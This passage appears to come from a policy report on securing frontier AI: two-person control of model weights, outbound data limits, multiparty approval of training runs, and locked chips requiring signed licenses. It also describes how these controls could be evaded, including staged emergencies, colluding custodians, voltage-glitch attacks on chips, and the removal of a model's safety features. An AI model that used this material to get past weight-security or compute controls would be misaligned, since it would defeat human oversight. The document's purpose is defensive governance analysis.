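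If the drives are encrypted, a lone courier or a thief who robs the courier can't use the weights without also obtaining the key. RAND's SL5 benchmark is stricter, requiring that any storage device leaving an isolated network hold no more than 1% of the full weights. The only exception is a sealed device that can run the model but never release the weights, and RAND knew of no such device in 2024.

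These steps would be tolerable for a model that moved a few times a year, but much more burdensome for a developer that trained one model across several sites, because the sites have to keep exchanging updates. Thiergart and colleagues speculate that such a developer might carry updates between sites once a day, but concede that training across sites may prove infeasible under the rule. Daily transfers would also require daily approvals, nearly all of them routine, and approval fatigue develops under these conditions.

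### Collusion and emergencies

NIST attaches two cautions to dual authorization, and the draft reproduces both. The first is that the two people may collude, so organizations should consider rotating the duty. A corrupt custodian who always works with the same colleague knows whom to recruit and has months to do it. If software picks the pair just before each operation, the custodian has to recruit several colleagues in advance or wait to be paired with one they have already recruited, and any colleague they approach may report them.

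Suppose a developer has ten custodians, two of whom are conspiring. Ten people form 45 possible pairs, so a random choice pairs the conspirators with probability 1/45, or about 2 percent. The chance that they are paired at least once is about 20 percent over ten operations and 89 percent over a hundred. Rotation therefore works best when operations are rare, and it gives the developer a limited time to discover the conspiracy.

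Rotation also requires a larger pool of custodians, any of whom may be corrupt. If each has an independent 2 percent chance of being corrupt, a fixed pair has a 0.04 percent chance that both are. A pool of ten has about a 1.6 percent chance of containing at least two corrupt members, who might eventually be on duty together. On these figures, rotation increases the risk from custodians who already work for the same foreign government when they are hired. It helps against custodians being recruited after they are hired. A developer could get much of that benefit from a fairly small pool, as long as nobody could predict or choose the pairings.

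NIST also cautions that dual authorization can be dangerous when public or environmental safety depends on an immediate response. Waiting for a second approval could allow a fire or a chemical leak to spread. Similarly, a night-shift employee at an AI developer might see that an attacker was controlling a model but be unable to shut it down without waking a colleague. The rule about rooms could also be hard to follow in an emergency. If one of two custodians collapsed in a Red Zone, the other would have to let in paramedics who had no clearance and could not all be escorted.

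A sensible response is to require two people for actions that expose the weights and only one for actions that protect them, much as a single Minuteman launch center can block a launch. One malicious or mistaken employee could then halt valuable work, but that may be acceptable because a developer can restart a model and cannot recover stolen weights. The draft's guidance on dual authorization includes no emergency procedure, so each developer would have to write its own. If that procedure let one person copy or decrypt weights in a crisis, an attacker could get around the two-person requirement by staging one.

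### Whether a company can vet its custodians

The whole arrangement depends on the custodians, and Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet them well enough. They call private vetting "inherently limited" and list its adequacy first among their open questions. A company may consult only sources legally open to private employers. Thiergart and colleagues are also unsure how to screen foreign citizens to an equivalent standard, or how much employee monitoring is feasible under California and Illinois law.

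They give this weakness as a reason for dual authorization, since a second person reduces the damage that one badly vetted custodian can do. But the second person has usually passed through the same vetting. A state that learned how to get one agent through the process could send another, which would be a common-cause failure. Estimates that RAND gathered from experts suggest that this danger is real. For attacks by the most capable states on an average technology company with only basic security, the experts put the chance of success above 80 percent for placing a trained candidate in a job, and gave the same rating to bribery and extortion. An SL5 developer would be a much harder target, but SL5 is supposed to stop these same attackers.

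Recruiters can also hide whom they work for. RAND points out that they can invent an identity and a purpose to suit the target's beliefs. They might tell a custodian who favors openness that the weights would go to academics, and tell another who fears rapid AI progress that copying the weights would help slow it. The two custodians could then cooperate in a theft for a government that neither would knowingly help.

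The SL5 Task Force's June copy of the standard describes two possible solutions. One is a formal partnership in which the government investigates and clears the custodians, which would give the strongest assurance but might need new legal authority. The other is the industry's own system of sensitivity levels. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo, the first author of RAND's 2024 report, also looks to the government and proposes a national program that would include personnel security. Even government clearance would not rule out betrayal. RAND's examples of successful recruitment include Robert Hanssen of the FBI and Ana Montes, who spied for Cuba within American intelligence for well over a decade.

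### A limit on outbound data

In case approval fails, the draft limits how fast data can leave, as Anthropic does. It requires hardware at the edge of the weight enclave to enforce the limit, and RAND gives the example of a cable with limited bandwidth. Even an attacker who controlled every computer in the enclave could not raise such a limit by changing a setting. Someone would have to replace the equipment, in a room where two people must always be present.

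The draft leaves the actual rate open, but RAND's figures show how a limit could work. If a model takes up one terabyte at 16 bits per weight, and the limit is 5 percent of the weights a year, RAND's example for SL4, the enclave could send out 50 gigabytes a year, or about 1.6 kilobytes a second. The whole model would take 20 years to leave. A thief could manage with less, because models still work fairly well when each weight is rounded to 4 bits, which would cut the file to 250 gigabytes and the time to five years. Part of a model may also be dangerous by itself, so RAND advises developers to assume that the useful size is at most a tenth of the stored size. For this model, a tenth is 100 gigabytes, which would take two years to send out. By then, newer models would probably have overtaken the stolen one.

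The table compares this limit with two others that RAND mentions.

| Outbound limit | Full model (1,000 GB) | 4-bit version (250 GB) | Tenfold discount (100 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of the weights a year | 20 years | 5 years | 2 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour | 285 years | 71 years | 29 years |
| 50 gigabytes a month | 20 months | 5 months | 2 months |

The second limit is an example for a single server at SL3. The third, 50 gigabytes, is RAND's ceiling at SL5 for everything that leaves an isolated network, including on disks. The SL4 limit on network connections still applies at SL5, so most of the 50 gigabytes could leave only on physical media, after several people had reviewed and approved it.

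The network limit pushes large transfers onto physical media, where the draft's rules require a second person. It does not slow a thief who carries out a drive, so two colluding custodians could still take a full copy in an afternoon unless another control, such as RAND's restriction on the size of storage devices, stopped them.

RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some thought them extremely useful and nearly painless, while others thought them ineffective and very harmful to legitimate work. Which view is right depends on whether the model is much larger than the outputs that have to leave the enclave, as Thiergart and colleagues explicitly assume. A rate of 1.6 kilobytes a second allows roughly 260 words of plain English a second, shared among everyone using the model. That might suit a small research group, but a developer running 10,000 AI agents would have about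 one word per agent every 40 seconds. Thiergart and colleagues suggest discarding the model's intermediate reasoning before its answers leave, or moving systems that need a lot of data into the enclave. The model could also send out only high-level plans for experiments, which less capable models outside would carry out.

The assumption would fail altogether if a much smaller model became dangerous. For a 20-gigabyte model, a limit of 5 percent a year would allow only about five words a second. A looser limit would make the model usable but let a thief steal it much sooner, and RAND accepts that limiting the rate might then no longer be workable. The ideas behind a model are smaller still, and a later RAND report on the techniques and design knowledge that drive AI progress finds them far harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's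 expertise. An employee can memorize an important idea and leave a Red Zone with it, without using the network or asking anyone to approve a copy.

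## The proposal for shared control over starting large training runs

Controls on model weights matter only after a developer has trained the model. By then, attackers can try to steal it and the developer's staff can use it. Some researchers have therefore proposed requiring several parties to agree before a very large training run can start.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes one version of this proposal. It examines how governments could regulate AI through "compute", the computing power that developers need. Compute suits this purpose better than code or data, which anyone can copy. A few companies make the necessary chips, and a data center full of them is hard to hide.

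Under the proposal, several parties would share control of a metaphorical "start switch" for training runs, or a single third party would hold it. These parties could be government regulators, independent auditors or an international body, and they would use digital "votes" and "vetoes" to decide how developers may use large amounts of compute. They would review the riskiest training runs and some inference jobs, in which a developer runs a finished model. Sastry and colleagues call the idea speculative and think perhaps only extreme scenarios would justify it. The 19 authors also disagree about which of the paper's mechanisms, if any, are desirable.

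In the proposal's technical sketch, a developer submits the workload it wants to run, and each party approves it with a digital signature. Chips modified for the purpose begin processing only if every signature is present.

Sastry and colleagues cite permissive action links as a precedent, describing them as systems that require several authorized people to unlock a nuclear weapon. However, one person with the full code can open such a lock. The requirement for a second person generally comes from the rules governing the weapon, while the lock lets a higher authority keep the code from the people who have the weapon. Permissive action links are therefore a good precedent for letting a third party control whether a training run starts, but a poor one for putting each run to a vote. A closer precedent for voting is the Minuteman squadron, in which any two of five crews can launch.

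### Two developers with keys to each other's systems

An older proposal, "shareable execution control", does not involve a regulator. Two institutions would give each other some control over their AI systems. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) listed the idea among 29 research directions that might reduce the risk of human extinction from AI.

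In a simple form of the proposal, companies A and B would each need the other's signature to start a large training run. If each company has an independent 10 percent chance of mistaking a dangerous run for a safe one, the chance that A starts such a run falls from 10 percent to 1 percent.

But competitors have a conflict of interest as key holders. B profits from delaying A, and would learn about A's plans by reviewing them. Fear of retaliation might stop B from refusing unfairly, since A could block B's next run, but the same fear could lead both companies to approve everything. An outside body would have less reason to refuse unfairly or approve everything, although it would usually know less about training. Critch and Krueger warn that none of their 29 research directions is guaranteed to help, especially if developers deploy the results carelessly or too early.

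### The unilateralist's curse

The main theoretical argument for shared control holds even if no one is corrupt or reckless. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several parties who can each take an action that affects everyone. All of them want the common good, but some overestimate the action's value and others underestimate it. If the action is harmful, the caution of most of the group doesn't prevent it, because the most optimistic member goes ahead. In one of their examples, each of twenty countries could cool the planet by releasing sulfate particles, and one does so even though the other nineteen decide against it.

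Their model gives the action a true value V*, which is negative if the action is harmful. Each party's estimate is V* plus a random error, and the party acts if its estimate is positive. If F(x) is the probability that the error is no greater than x, a party wrongly goes ahead with a harmful action with probability p = 1 − F(−V*). With N parties whose errors are independent, the probability that at least one goes ahead is:

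P = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose five developers could each start the same dangerous training run, and each wrongly judges it safe with probability 0.1. The chance that at least one proceeds is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 0.41. That chance falls to 0.0086 if three of the five must agree, and to 0.00001 if all five must.

The probability p that any one developer starts the run depends on how harmful the run is. If errors are normally distributed, p is 0.1 when the harm is about 1.3 times the standard error of the estimates. When the harm equals one standard error, p rises to 0.16, and with four developers there is about an even chance that at least one starts. Commercial pressure, which the model leaves out, would probably raise p for all the developers at once.

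Developers could in theory correct for the curse without a lock. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that they could share their evidence, or each demand a larger expected benefit before acting. In one version of the model, where true values and errors both have a standard deviation of one, a party should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54 when there are two parties, or 1 when there are four. In an earlier draft, *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2013), Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas observe that even letting the tallest party decide for everyone would remove the group's bias towards action. But any of these remedies fails if one developer ignores it, whereas a start switch would also bind a developer who disagreed.

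The historical case for restraint is weaker than the mathematical one. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online reply, argues that acting without society's consent has usually been beneficial, and points out that Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg concede that history does not clearly support their principle. Their examples include a disaster, an Australian landowner's release of a few English rabbits in 1859, but societies have also benefited a good deal from people who ignored the majority. The reply's argument is weaker when a mistake cannot be reversed. Deleting a dangerous model after training reverses the mistake only if nobody has already stolen or released it.

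### Votes and vetoes

Requiring every key holder to agree creates the opposite problem, because any one of them can block a good run. If each of five key holders wrongly refuses a good run with probability 0.1, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 0.41. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same curse in reverse and give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution that the others support.

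The table shows both kinds of error, again assuming that each judgment is wrong with an independent probability of 0.1.

| Who decides | Chance that a bad run goes ahead | Chance that a good run is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of five developers | 0.41 | 0.00001 |
| One outside body | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 2 of 5 key holders | 0.081 | 0.0005 |
| 3 of 5 key holders | 0.0086 | 0.0086 |
| 4 of 5 key holders | 0.0005 | 0.081 |
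| 5 of 5 key holders | 0.00001 | 0.41 |

Requiring one third party's approval is much better than unilateral action at stopping bad runs, but it is only as reliable as that party's judgment. A three-out-of-five vote is better on both counts. The technical sketch in Sastry and colleagues, in which chips do not start a run until every party signs, corresponds to the last row and gives each party a veto.

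The best threshold depends on how much worse it is to allow a bad run than to lose a good one. Moving from three approvals to four subtracts 0.0081 from the probability of allowing a bad run but adds 0.0729, nine times as much, to the probability of blocking a good one. If one proposed run in ten is bad, there are nine good runs for every bad one, so four approvals are better than three only if a bad run does more than 81 times as much harm as losing a good one. For five approvals to be better than four, the ratio must exceed 6,561. Someone who thinks a training run could kill millions of people might still require five, while someone who expects failures to be expensive but recoverable would probably require only three. A refusal that only delays a good run does less harm than one that ends it, which favors a stricter rule.

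The case for unanimity weakens if the key holders' mistakes are not independent. All five might rely on the same safety tests, supplied by the developer. Suppose one bad run in twenty looks safe to everyone because of flaws in these tests. Unanimity would then allow about 5 percent of bad runs, and requiring only three approvals would allow about 6 percent, but unanimity would still block far more good runs. A second set of tests from an independent laboratory would then be more useful than two additional signatures.

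### The power of a veto holder

Sastry and colleagues recognize that shared control could spread power or concentrate it. It would stop a lone developer from imposing large risks on everyone else, but each party with a veto could block technical progress. They note that well-meant efforts to give many stakeholders a veto have blocked desirable projects, and sometimes progress towards the goals the vetoes were meant to serve.

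They answer that whether the policy is desirable will depend on its details. For compute controls in general, they recommend laws that limit what regulators may control and what information they may demand, along with judicial review, public reports and protection for whistleblowers. They would exempt small-scale computing and reserve advance controls for harms too large to compensate afterwards.

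These safeguards would restrain an abusive regulator but might not help a developer whose chips sat idle during a long court case. Requiring less than unanimous approval deals with the problem more directly, because a holder who refuses for selfish reasons would have to persuade others to refuse too. The law could also make a refusal lapse after a few weeks unless the holder gave reasons.

### What outside key holders would need to know

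A key holder must know something about a training run to judge it. The relevant details may be among a developer's most valuable secrets, which some companies show only to selected employees. Every outside reviewer is another person who could leak them to a competitor or a foreign government.

Sastry and colleagues would limit what the holders see. They also suggest research on zero-knowledge proofs, which are cryptographic methods for proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. A developer might be able to prove that a run would stay below a certain size without disclosing the model's design. They compare this to the "information barriers" that engineers have developed for nuclear arms control, which reveal just enough about a warhead to confirm that a country is keeping an agreement.

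Such methods work best when everyone knows in advance which fact to check. Nobody has a formula for predicting whether a new model will be dangerous, so a developer can't simply prove that it won't be. A careful reviewer would want to examine the test results and ask follow-up questions, and each answer might reveal more of the design.

AI companies have since become more willing to give outsiders access. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to host evaluators from several independent organizations and give them access to systems and data comparable to what its internal risk teams have. The evaluators would verify safety practices and report incidents, but the stated plan gives them no power to approve or refuse a training run. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House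 has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Some of these evaluators and auditors could learn enough to serve as key holders, but an auditor whom the developer hires and can dismiss would not be very independent.

### Whether compute identifies the dangerous runs

A start switch also needs a rule for which runs require approval. American policy has often used a threshold of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. At the speed that Sastry and colleagues assume for Nvidia's H100 chip, a run of that size would occupy 50,000 chips for about 11 weeks.

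The amount of compute used to train a model is an imperfect sign of how dangerous it is. Sastry and colleagues point out that AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. A similar specialized model might help someone design a pathogen. Small changes after training can also matter. Researchers removed the safety features from a version of Meta's Llama 2 using one chip and only $200. Better algorithms steadily reduce the compute needed for a given ability. If that compute fell by two-thirds a year, for illustration, a threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10²⁴ within three years to cover the same abilities. That is about a fifth of the estimated compute used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

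Sastry and colleagues reply that as long as larger runs produce better models, the most capable models should still need the most compute. A few companies will train them, and regulators can update the threshold every year. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes a more modest case, in which a threshold only selects models for a closer look and regulators decide what to do after testing them.

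Evidence bearing on the first reply came in December 2026, when Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took no more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Many took considerably less. In *backslashN's Shortform*, an online post about the disclosure, backslashN (2026) notes that the totals include training after the initial stage. The writer worries that computing clusters too small for regulators to monitor may soon be enough to train dangerous models. A commenter replied that Anthropic's largest models may have used more compute, since the disclosure said only "most".

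A start switch set at 10²⁶ might therefore have covered Anthropic's strongest models of 2026 but would have missed most of the others. The evidence shows that a fixed threshold can miss models at or near the frontier, and that regulators would have to lower it to keep covering them. It does not refute the claim that the very best models need the most compute.

A lower threshold would bring more requests. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will have exceeded 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Key holders could review a few hundred runs over several years without much risk of approval fatigue, although experimental runs that never become finished models could add requests. The burden would grow quickly if the threshold had to fall another tenfold.

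Total training compute is also a weaker indicator of a model's ability than it once was. Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve a model's reasoning after its initial training, or pretraining. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* explains that this later stage has produced large gains for relatively little compute, so the combined total becomes a worse indicator as the later stage grows. The UK AI Security Institute's *More compute, more capability* found that a model's measured ability also depends on how much compute it may use while working on a task. The 2024 proposal includes large inference jobs, which would help with this second problem, but only when one customer or developer uses a conspicuous amount of compute.

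Regulators could instead measure the model. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies adopt "common limits" based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the initial stage of training. A company would commit not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but warned that loss has drawbacks as the basis for a limit, such as not reflecting later reinforcement learning.

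Researchers can forecast a model's loss before training it. Key holders could approve the start of a run based on that forecast, then check the actual loss at intervals before allowing the run to continue. Under Pachocki's proposal, each company would apply the limits to itself, so there would be no outside key holders.

### Approval in the bills before Congress

Congress has not passed a law requiring approval to train or release a frontier model. The closest bill to a general licensing system is Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which he introduced on December 3, 2026, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Schiff had already called for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

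Hashim and colleagues report that the MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model, and that independent organizations would do the testing. The government would in effect share control with the developer, but at a later stage than in the 2024 proposal. A developer could still train a dangerous model without permission, and a thief could steal it while the application was pending. The advantage of approval at this stage is that testers can examine a finished model instead of relying on forecasts.

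The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and one Republican in the House, would apply earlier in development. It would let the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation require limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models", which could include compute. This is closer to control over starting training runs, but one agency would oversee the limits, and no group of key holders would vote on each run. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the current bills, but most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

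Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act relies on emergency orders. In its July version, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model's development after finding in writing that it presented an imminent catastrophic risk (Office of Rep. Trahan, *FRONTIER Act section by section*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill. Like a Minuteman crew's power to block a launch, an emergency order works only if someone notices the danger and acts in time.

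## Proposals for chips and weights that stay locked without several signatures

Some researchers have proposed that AI chips, or the models trained on them, stay locked until several key holders agree to unlock them. Under some of these designs, the key holders must also keep renewing their agreement.

### A weekly signature for every large AI machine

The simplest design is in *d/acc* (2025), where Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposes adding a trusted chip to industrial AI hardware, but not to consumer devices. The hardware would keep running only if it received a signature every week from each of three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The goal is to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two at a critical moment. Buterin would turn to this only if legal liability for harm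 from AI seemed too weak.

The three bodies would sign a message authorizing the machines to run for the coming week. Data centers would pass the signatures to their machines, and the trusted chip in each machine would check them. If a signature was missing when the week ran out, the machine would stop. Buterin does not say who could replace one of the three bodies, or whether the machines would tolerate a late signature.

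The signatures would not name any machine, so the bodies could not authorize one machine without authorizing all the others. Buterin thinks militaries are the most likely source of an AI catastrophe and expects ordinary safety laws to exempt them. The bodies could still try to give a week's signatures privately to a favored army. To prevent this, the proposal includes an option for the chips to also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain, where anyone could use them.

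This all-or-nothing feature also means that the bodies could not stop one reckless developer without stopping every hospital and laboratory that used the same kind of hardware. They would probably sign almost every week, and an official who signs 52 times a year without ever refusing may soon leave the job to a script, in which case the chips would stop only if somebody remembered to turn the script off.

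Buterin argues that the lock would do developers little harm until the signing bodies used it, and that having to connect every week would be enough of a nuisance to discourage anyone from extending the lock to home computers. But he describes both liability and the lock as "temporary stopgaps", because a laptop will probably be able to do within five years what now takes a supercomputer.

### Permission that expires

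The owner of a chip controls what information reaches it, and so can block a command to stop. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that an expiring license is the only reliable way to shut a chip down remotely, because the chip stops unless the key holders renew the license. One-time permission, such as approval to start a training run, is less work for the key holders, but they cannot withdraw it when they learn something new.

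The renewal interval determines how soon a refusal takes effect. Chips with weekly licenses stop within seven days, while those with three-month licenses may run for another three months. The chip also has to measure how much time has passed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest a secure clock or a counter of the chip's working cycles, but warn that an owner could secretly leave a chip idle to save up cycles. Licenses can arrive by any channel, so an isolated network could receive them through a one-way link that lets no data out.

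Frequent renewal also brings accidental stoppages. Suppose each of Buterin's three bodies independently misses any given week with probability 0.01, perhaps because of a power cut or a lost key. All three sign in a given week with probability 0.99³, or about 0.97, and in all 52 weeks of a year with probability 0.99¹⁵⁶, or about 0.21. The chance of at least one stoppage in a year is therefore about 79 percent, and the average number is about 1.5. Each stoppage would halt every covered machine in the world until the missing signature arrived.

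Spare key holders or a grace period would prevent most of these accidents. The table uses the same 0.01 chance of missing each renewal. With the grace period, machines stop only after two consecutive weeks without a full set of signatures.

| Renewal rule | Chance of an accidental stoppage in a year | Refusals needed to stop the chips | Longest wait before a refusal takes effect |
|---|---|---|---|
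| 3 of 3, weekly | 79% | 1 | 1 week |
| 3 of 3, weekly, with one week's grace | 4% | 1 | 2 weeks |
| 3 of 4, weekly | 3% | 2 | 1 week |
| 3 of 5, weekly | 0.05% | 3 | 1 week |
| 2 of 3, every three months | 0.1% | 2 | 3 months |

The grace period and the fourth key holder prevent about the same number of accidental stops, but they affect deliberate ones differently. Any one body can still halt the chips under a grace period, though it takes up to a week longer, while adding a fourth key holder means two bodies must refuse to sign. The grace period is better if the main fear is that the world will fail to pause in time, and the fourth key holder is better if it is that one body will refuse for selfish reasons. The figures assume that a missed signature one week doesn't make another more likely the next. But a strike or a cyberattack could keep a body from signing for a month, and then only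 extra key holders would help.

### Who may change a chip's rules

Buterin's key holders can only say yes or no to all the machines together. Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple propose a more adaptable system, developed from an idea of Dalrymple's, called flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a "guarantee processor" that monitors what goes in and out. This processor could produce trustworthy reports, for example that a model took less than a certain amount of computing to train. It could also enforce rules, such as blocking a training run above a set size unless the model passed safety tests or several states had signed their approval.

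The rules are software, so control of the chips belongs to whoever may sign new software. Petrie and Aarne set out the check in a few lines of code:

1. The guarantee processor computes a hash of the proposed software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the software.
2. It goes through the signatures on that hash, ignoring any from a signer who is not on its list and any second signature from the same signer.
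3. It accepts the update once it has counted k valid signatures. If there are too few, it keeps the old rules.

The first list of key holders goes into the processor at the factory. A properly signed update can later change the list or the number of signatures that further updates need. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three states could therefore sign an update removing the other two. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for sweeping changes than for adjusting a number within a fixed range. Removing a key holder would seem to need the strictest requirement.

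*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers treaties between states, starts from the requirement that all key holders sign any change to the rules. The key holders would be major states or blocs, and smaller states might share a key. Requiring unanimity would prevent any group from writing rules that throttled another state's chips, but the rules could be only as strict as the least worried key holder would accept.

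The rules would also expire, perhaps after three months, and a chip without current rules would lock. Otherwise an owner could avoid a stricter update by never installing it. But if every update needs unanimity, expiry lets one state shut down all the chips by refusing to sign. A state that had secretly learned to unlock its own chips would have a strong motive to refuse, because only its rivals' chips would stop. The treaty design therefore lets a majority extend the existing rules without changing them.

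If any single state could extend the rules, it could publicly sign a stricter update, then secretly extend the old rules for some of its own data centers, where the chips could not detect that an update existed. Requiring a majority prevents one state from doing this alone. With only three key holders, however, two could refuse the extension to extract concessions from the third. As a further protection, states could keep their signing keys inside guarantee processors that number everything they sign and never sign two conflicting versions.

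These disputes would matter less if expired chips fell back on a permanent set of basic rules instead of locking. The rules might allow small-scale computing and the use of models that the key holders had already approved as safe. *International Security Applications* compares them to a bill of rights. But nobody could force owners to install corrections, so a mistake in the rules might last as long as the chips.

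The same work doubts that states should lock chips at all if trustworthy reports would be enough. Its argument rests on a simple model of two rival states. Keeping an agreement is worth 1 to each state, winning an AI race is worth W, and losing the race or suffering a catastrophe is worth 0. If D is the probability that a race ends in catastrophe and P is the probability that the first state to break the agreement wins, breaking it pays only when:

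W × (1 − D) × P > 1

With W at 1.5 and D at 0.1, P has to be above 0.74. When chips only report how their owners use them, the other state can start racing as soon as it detects a violation, which keeps P fairly close to 0.5. When chips lock, a state that finds a way to unlock its own can build a long lead while its rival's chips remain locked. A working lock prevents violations, whereas reporting only reveals them, but a lock that fails for only one side may be more dangerous than no lock.

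### Encrypted weights and the key that releases them

Model locking restricts what happens to a model after training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes it in a plan for a global "pause button" on very large training runs. They credit the idea to the flexHEG researchers, whose *FlexHEG Interim Report 2024* lists encryption of exported weights among the controls that flexHEG hardware could enforce.

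During training, a secure processor would encrypt any weights that left the chip. The developer could train and test the model on these chips, but copies taken elsewhere would be unreadable. To deploy the model, the developer would apply to an oversight body, such as a national regulator, a treaty organization or a group of safety evaluators. If the body judged the model safe enough, it would release a decryption key. In a stricter version, several parties would have to release the key jointly.

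Al Ramiah and colleagues leave the details of joint release open. One method would be to divide the key among the parties with Shamir's scheme, so that no machine would need to check a signature. The secure processor would have to create the shares itself, since anyone who handled the whole key at the start could keep a copy. To replace a party, the others could issue a new set of shares, but the old shares would still work together unless their holders destroyed them.

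Once an oversight body releases a decryption key, it cannot take the key back, and whoever receives it can decrypt the weights, copy them and pass them on. Petrie and colleagues would avoid this by never releasing a key that works on ordinary computers. The chip that held the weights would encrypt them for one particular receiving chip, which would have its own guarantee processor and could prevent them from being sent anywhere unprotected. If the receiving chip also needed a current license to run the model, the key holders could withdraw their permission later. These protections depend on the enclosures, since anyone who extracted the weights from a single chip could run them without a license.

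Al Ramiah and colleagues acknowledge that model locking does not stop the developer from using the model for harmful purposes on the chips that trained it. They recommend combining the lock with limits on training.

### Chips already sold

Locks in new chips would not affect the chips already in data centers. Petrie and Aarne estimate that manufacturers would need one to four years to add guarantee processors to all the leading designs. Older chips would then remain useful at the frontier for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, for a total of 3.7 to 7.9 years.

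Buterin's target of 90 to 99 percent leaves room for some unlocked chips. Suppose the world's AI computing power keeps doubling every ten months, the rate Epoch AI has estimated for Nvidia's chips, and that every new chip has a lock. Unlocked chips would fall below 10 percent of the total after about 33 months and below 1 percent after about five and a half years.

Changing the firmware, the low-level software built into a chip, would be faster. Petrie's *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) proposed firmware that disables a chip unless it has an unused license from a regulator. It estimated that existing chips could support this within a year, and found that Nvidia's H100 appeared to have the necessary security features. In the version Al Ramiah and colleagues describe, each license covers a fixed number of operations instead of a fixed time, and the chip stops or slows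 down sharply when they run out. The weakness is that firmware has only the physical protection the chip had when it was sold.

Governments could also keep track of the older chips. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt work on superhuman AI until it is safe, summarizes its proposed treaty in *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026). Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would register and monitor every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which would detect misuse but not prevent it.

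### An owner with time and tools

The owner of a locked chip can attack it in private, without forging a signature or corrupting a key holder. In one well-known attack, a technician disturbs the chip's power supply just as it checks a signature, and a chip without protection against this may accept unsigned software. Requiring more signatures does not prevent the attack, because it bypasses the check for all of them at once.

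The flexHEG design relies on the enclosure to keep such tools away from the chip. A fine mesh of wires could run through the enclosure's walls, so that drilling a hole would change the mesh's electrical resistance. The device would then erase its secret keys, or destroy itself by discharging capacitors into its circuits. AI chips are harder to seal than most because a single one can give off 1,200 watts of heat, which air or liquid has to carry out through the enclosure.

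Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably break into the best existing enclosures, and say the cost per chip is hard to estimate. But anyone training a frontier model would have to open thousands of chips, and inspectors or cameras would have a good chance of detecting this. A software flaw would be more dangerous because it might unlock a very large number of chips at once without anyone touching them.

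*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes distributing thousands of small security blocks across the chip, each of which would stop some essential operation unless it verified current authorization. An attacker would have to disable a great many of them. Each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use fewer than 400 million, or about half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

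### Pressure on the key holders

A state could get around the lock by forcing the key holders to sign. International bodies have headquarters, and a host government can threaten their staff or seize their signing equipment. The number of bodies a state would need to control depends on the threshold. Under Buterin's 3-of-3 rule, a state that controlled one body could stop AI machines everywhere, but it would need all three to keep them running against others' wishes. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it would need three bodies to do either.

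*International Security Applications* also mentions an arrangement in which a license from any one of several major states is enough to keep a device running. This protects owners against a hostile government, but makes a pause very hard to achieve, because one dissenting state could keep all the chips running.

Buterin does not discuss coercion by a host state. The requirement for a body without military ties makes it less likely that all three bodies want the same thing, but if all three had their offices in one country, its government could pressure them all. Placing them in rival countries would help. The flexHEG treaty design mostly avoids this problem because the key holders are states that can guard their own officials and equipment. A powerful state could still use trade or military threats to get a weaker one's signature.

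A state that can make its own advanced chips could also leave the system by producing them without locks. The flexHEG researchers accept this, but expect it to happen gradually enough for other states to react.

### What engineers have built so far

Buterin's essay describes no prototype. In September 2025, Al Ramiah and colleagues still called flexHEGs conceptual and, based on earlier research at MIRI, estimated that model locking was one to five years away.

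Some of the parts exist, but nobody has yet combined them into a large cluster that several key holders control together. Nvidia sells chips with confidential computing, which encrypts data while the chip is working on it and lets others verify the chip's configuration. According to Petrie and colleagues, another group has used this technology to prototype a test that keeps the developer's model secret from the tester and the tester's questions secret from the developer. IBM and a company called Private Machines sell small cryptographic devices with the highest US government rating for resisting physical attack.

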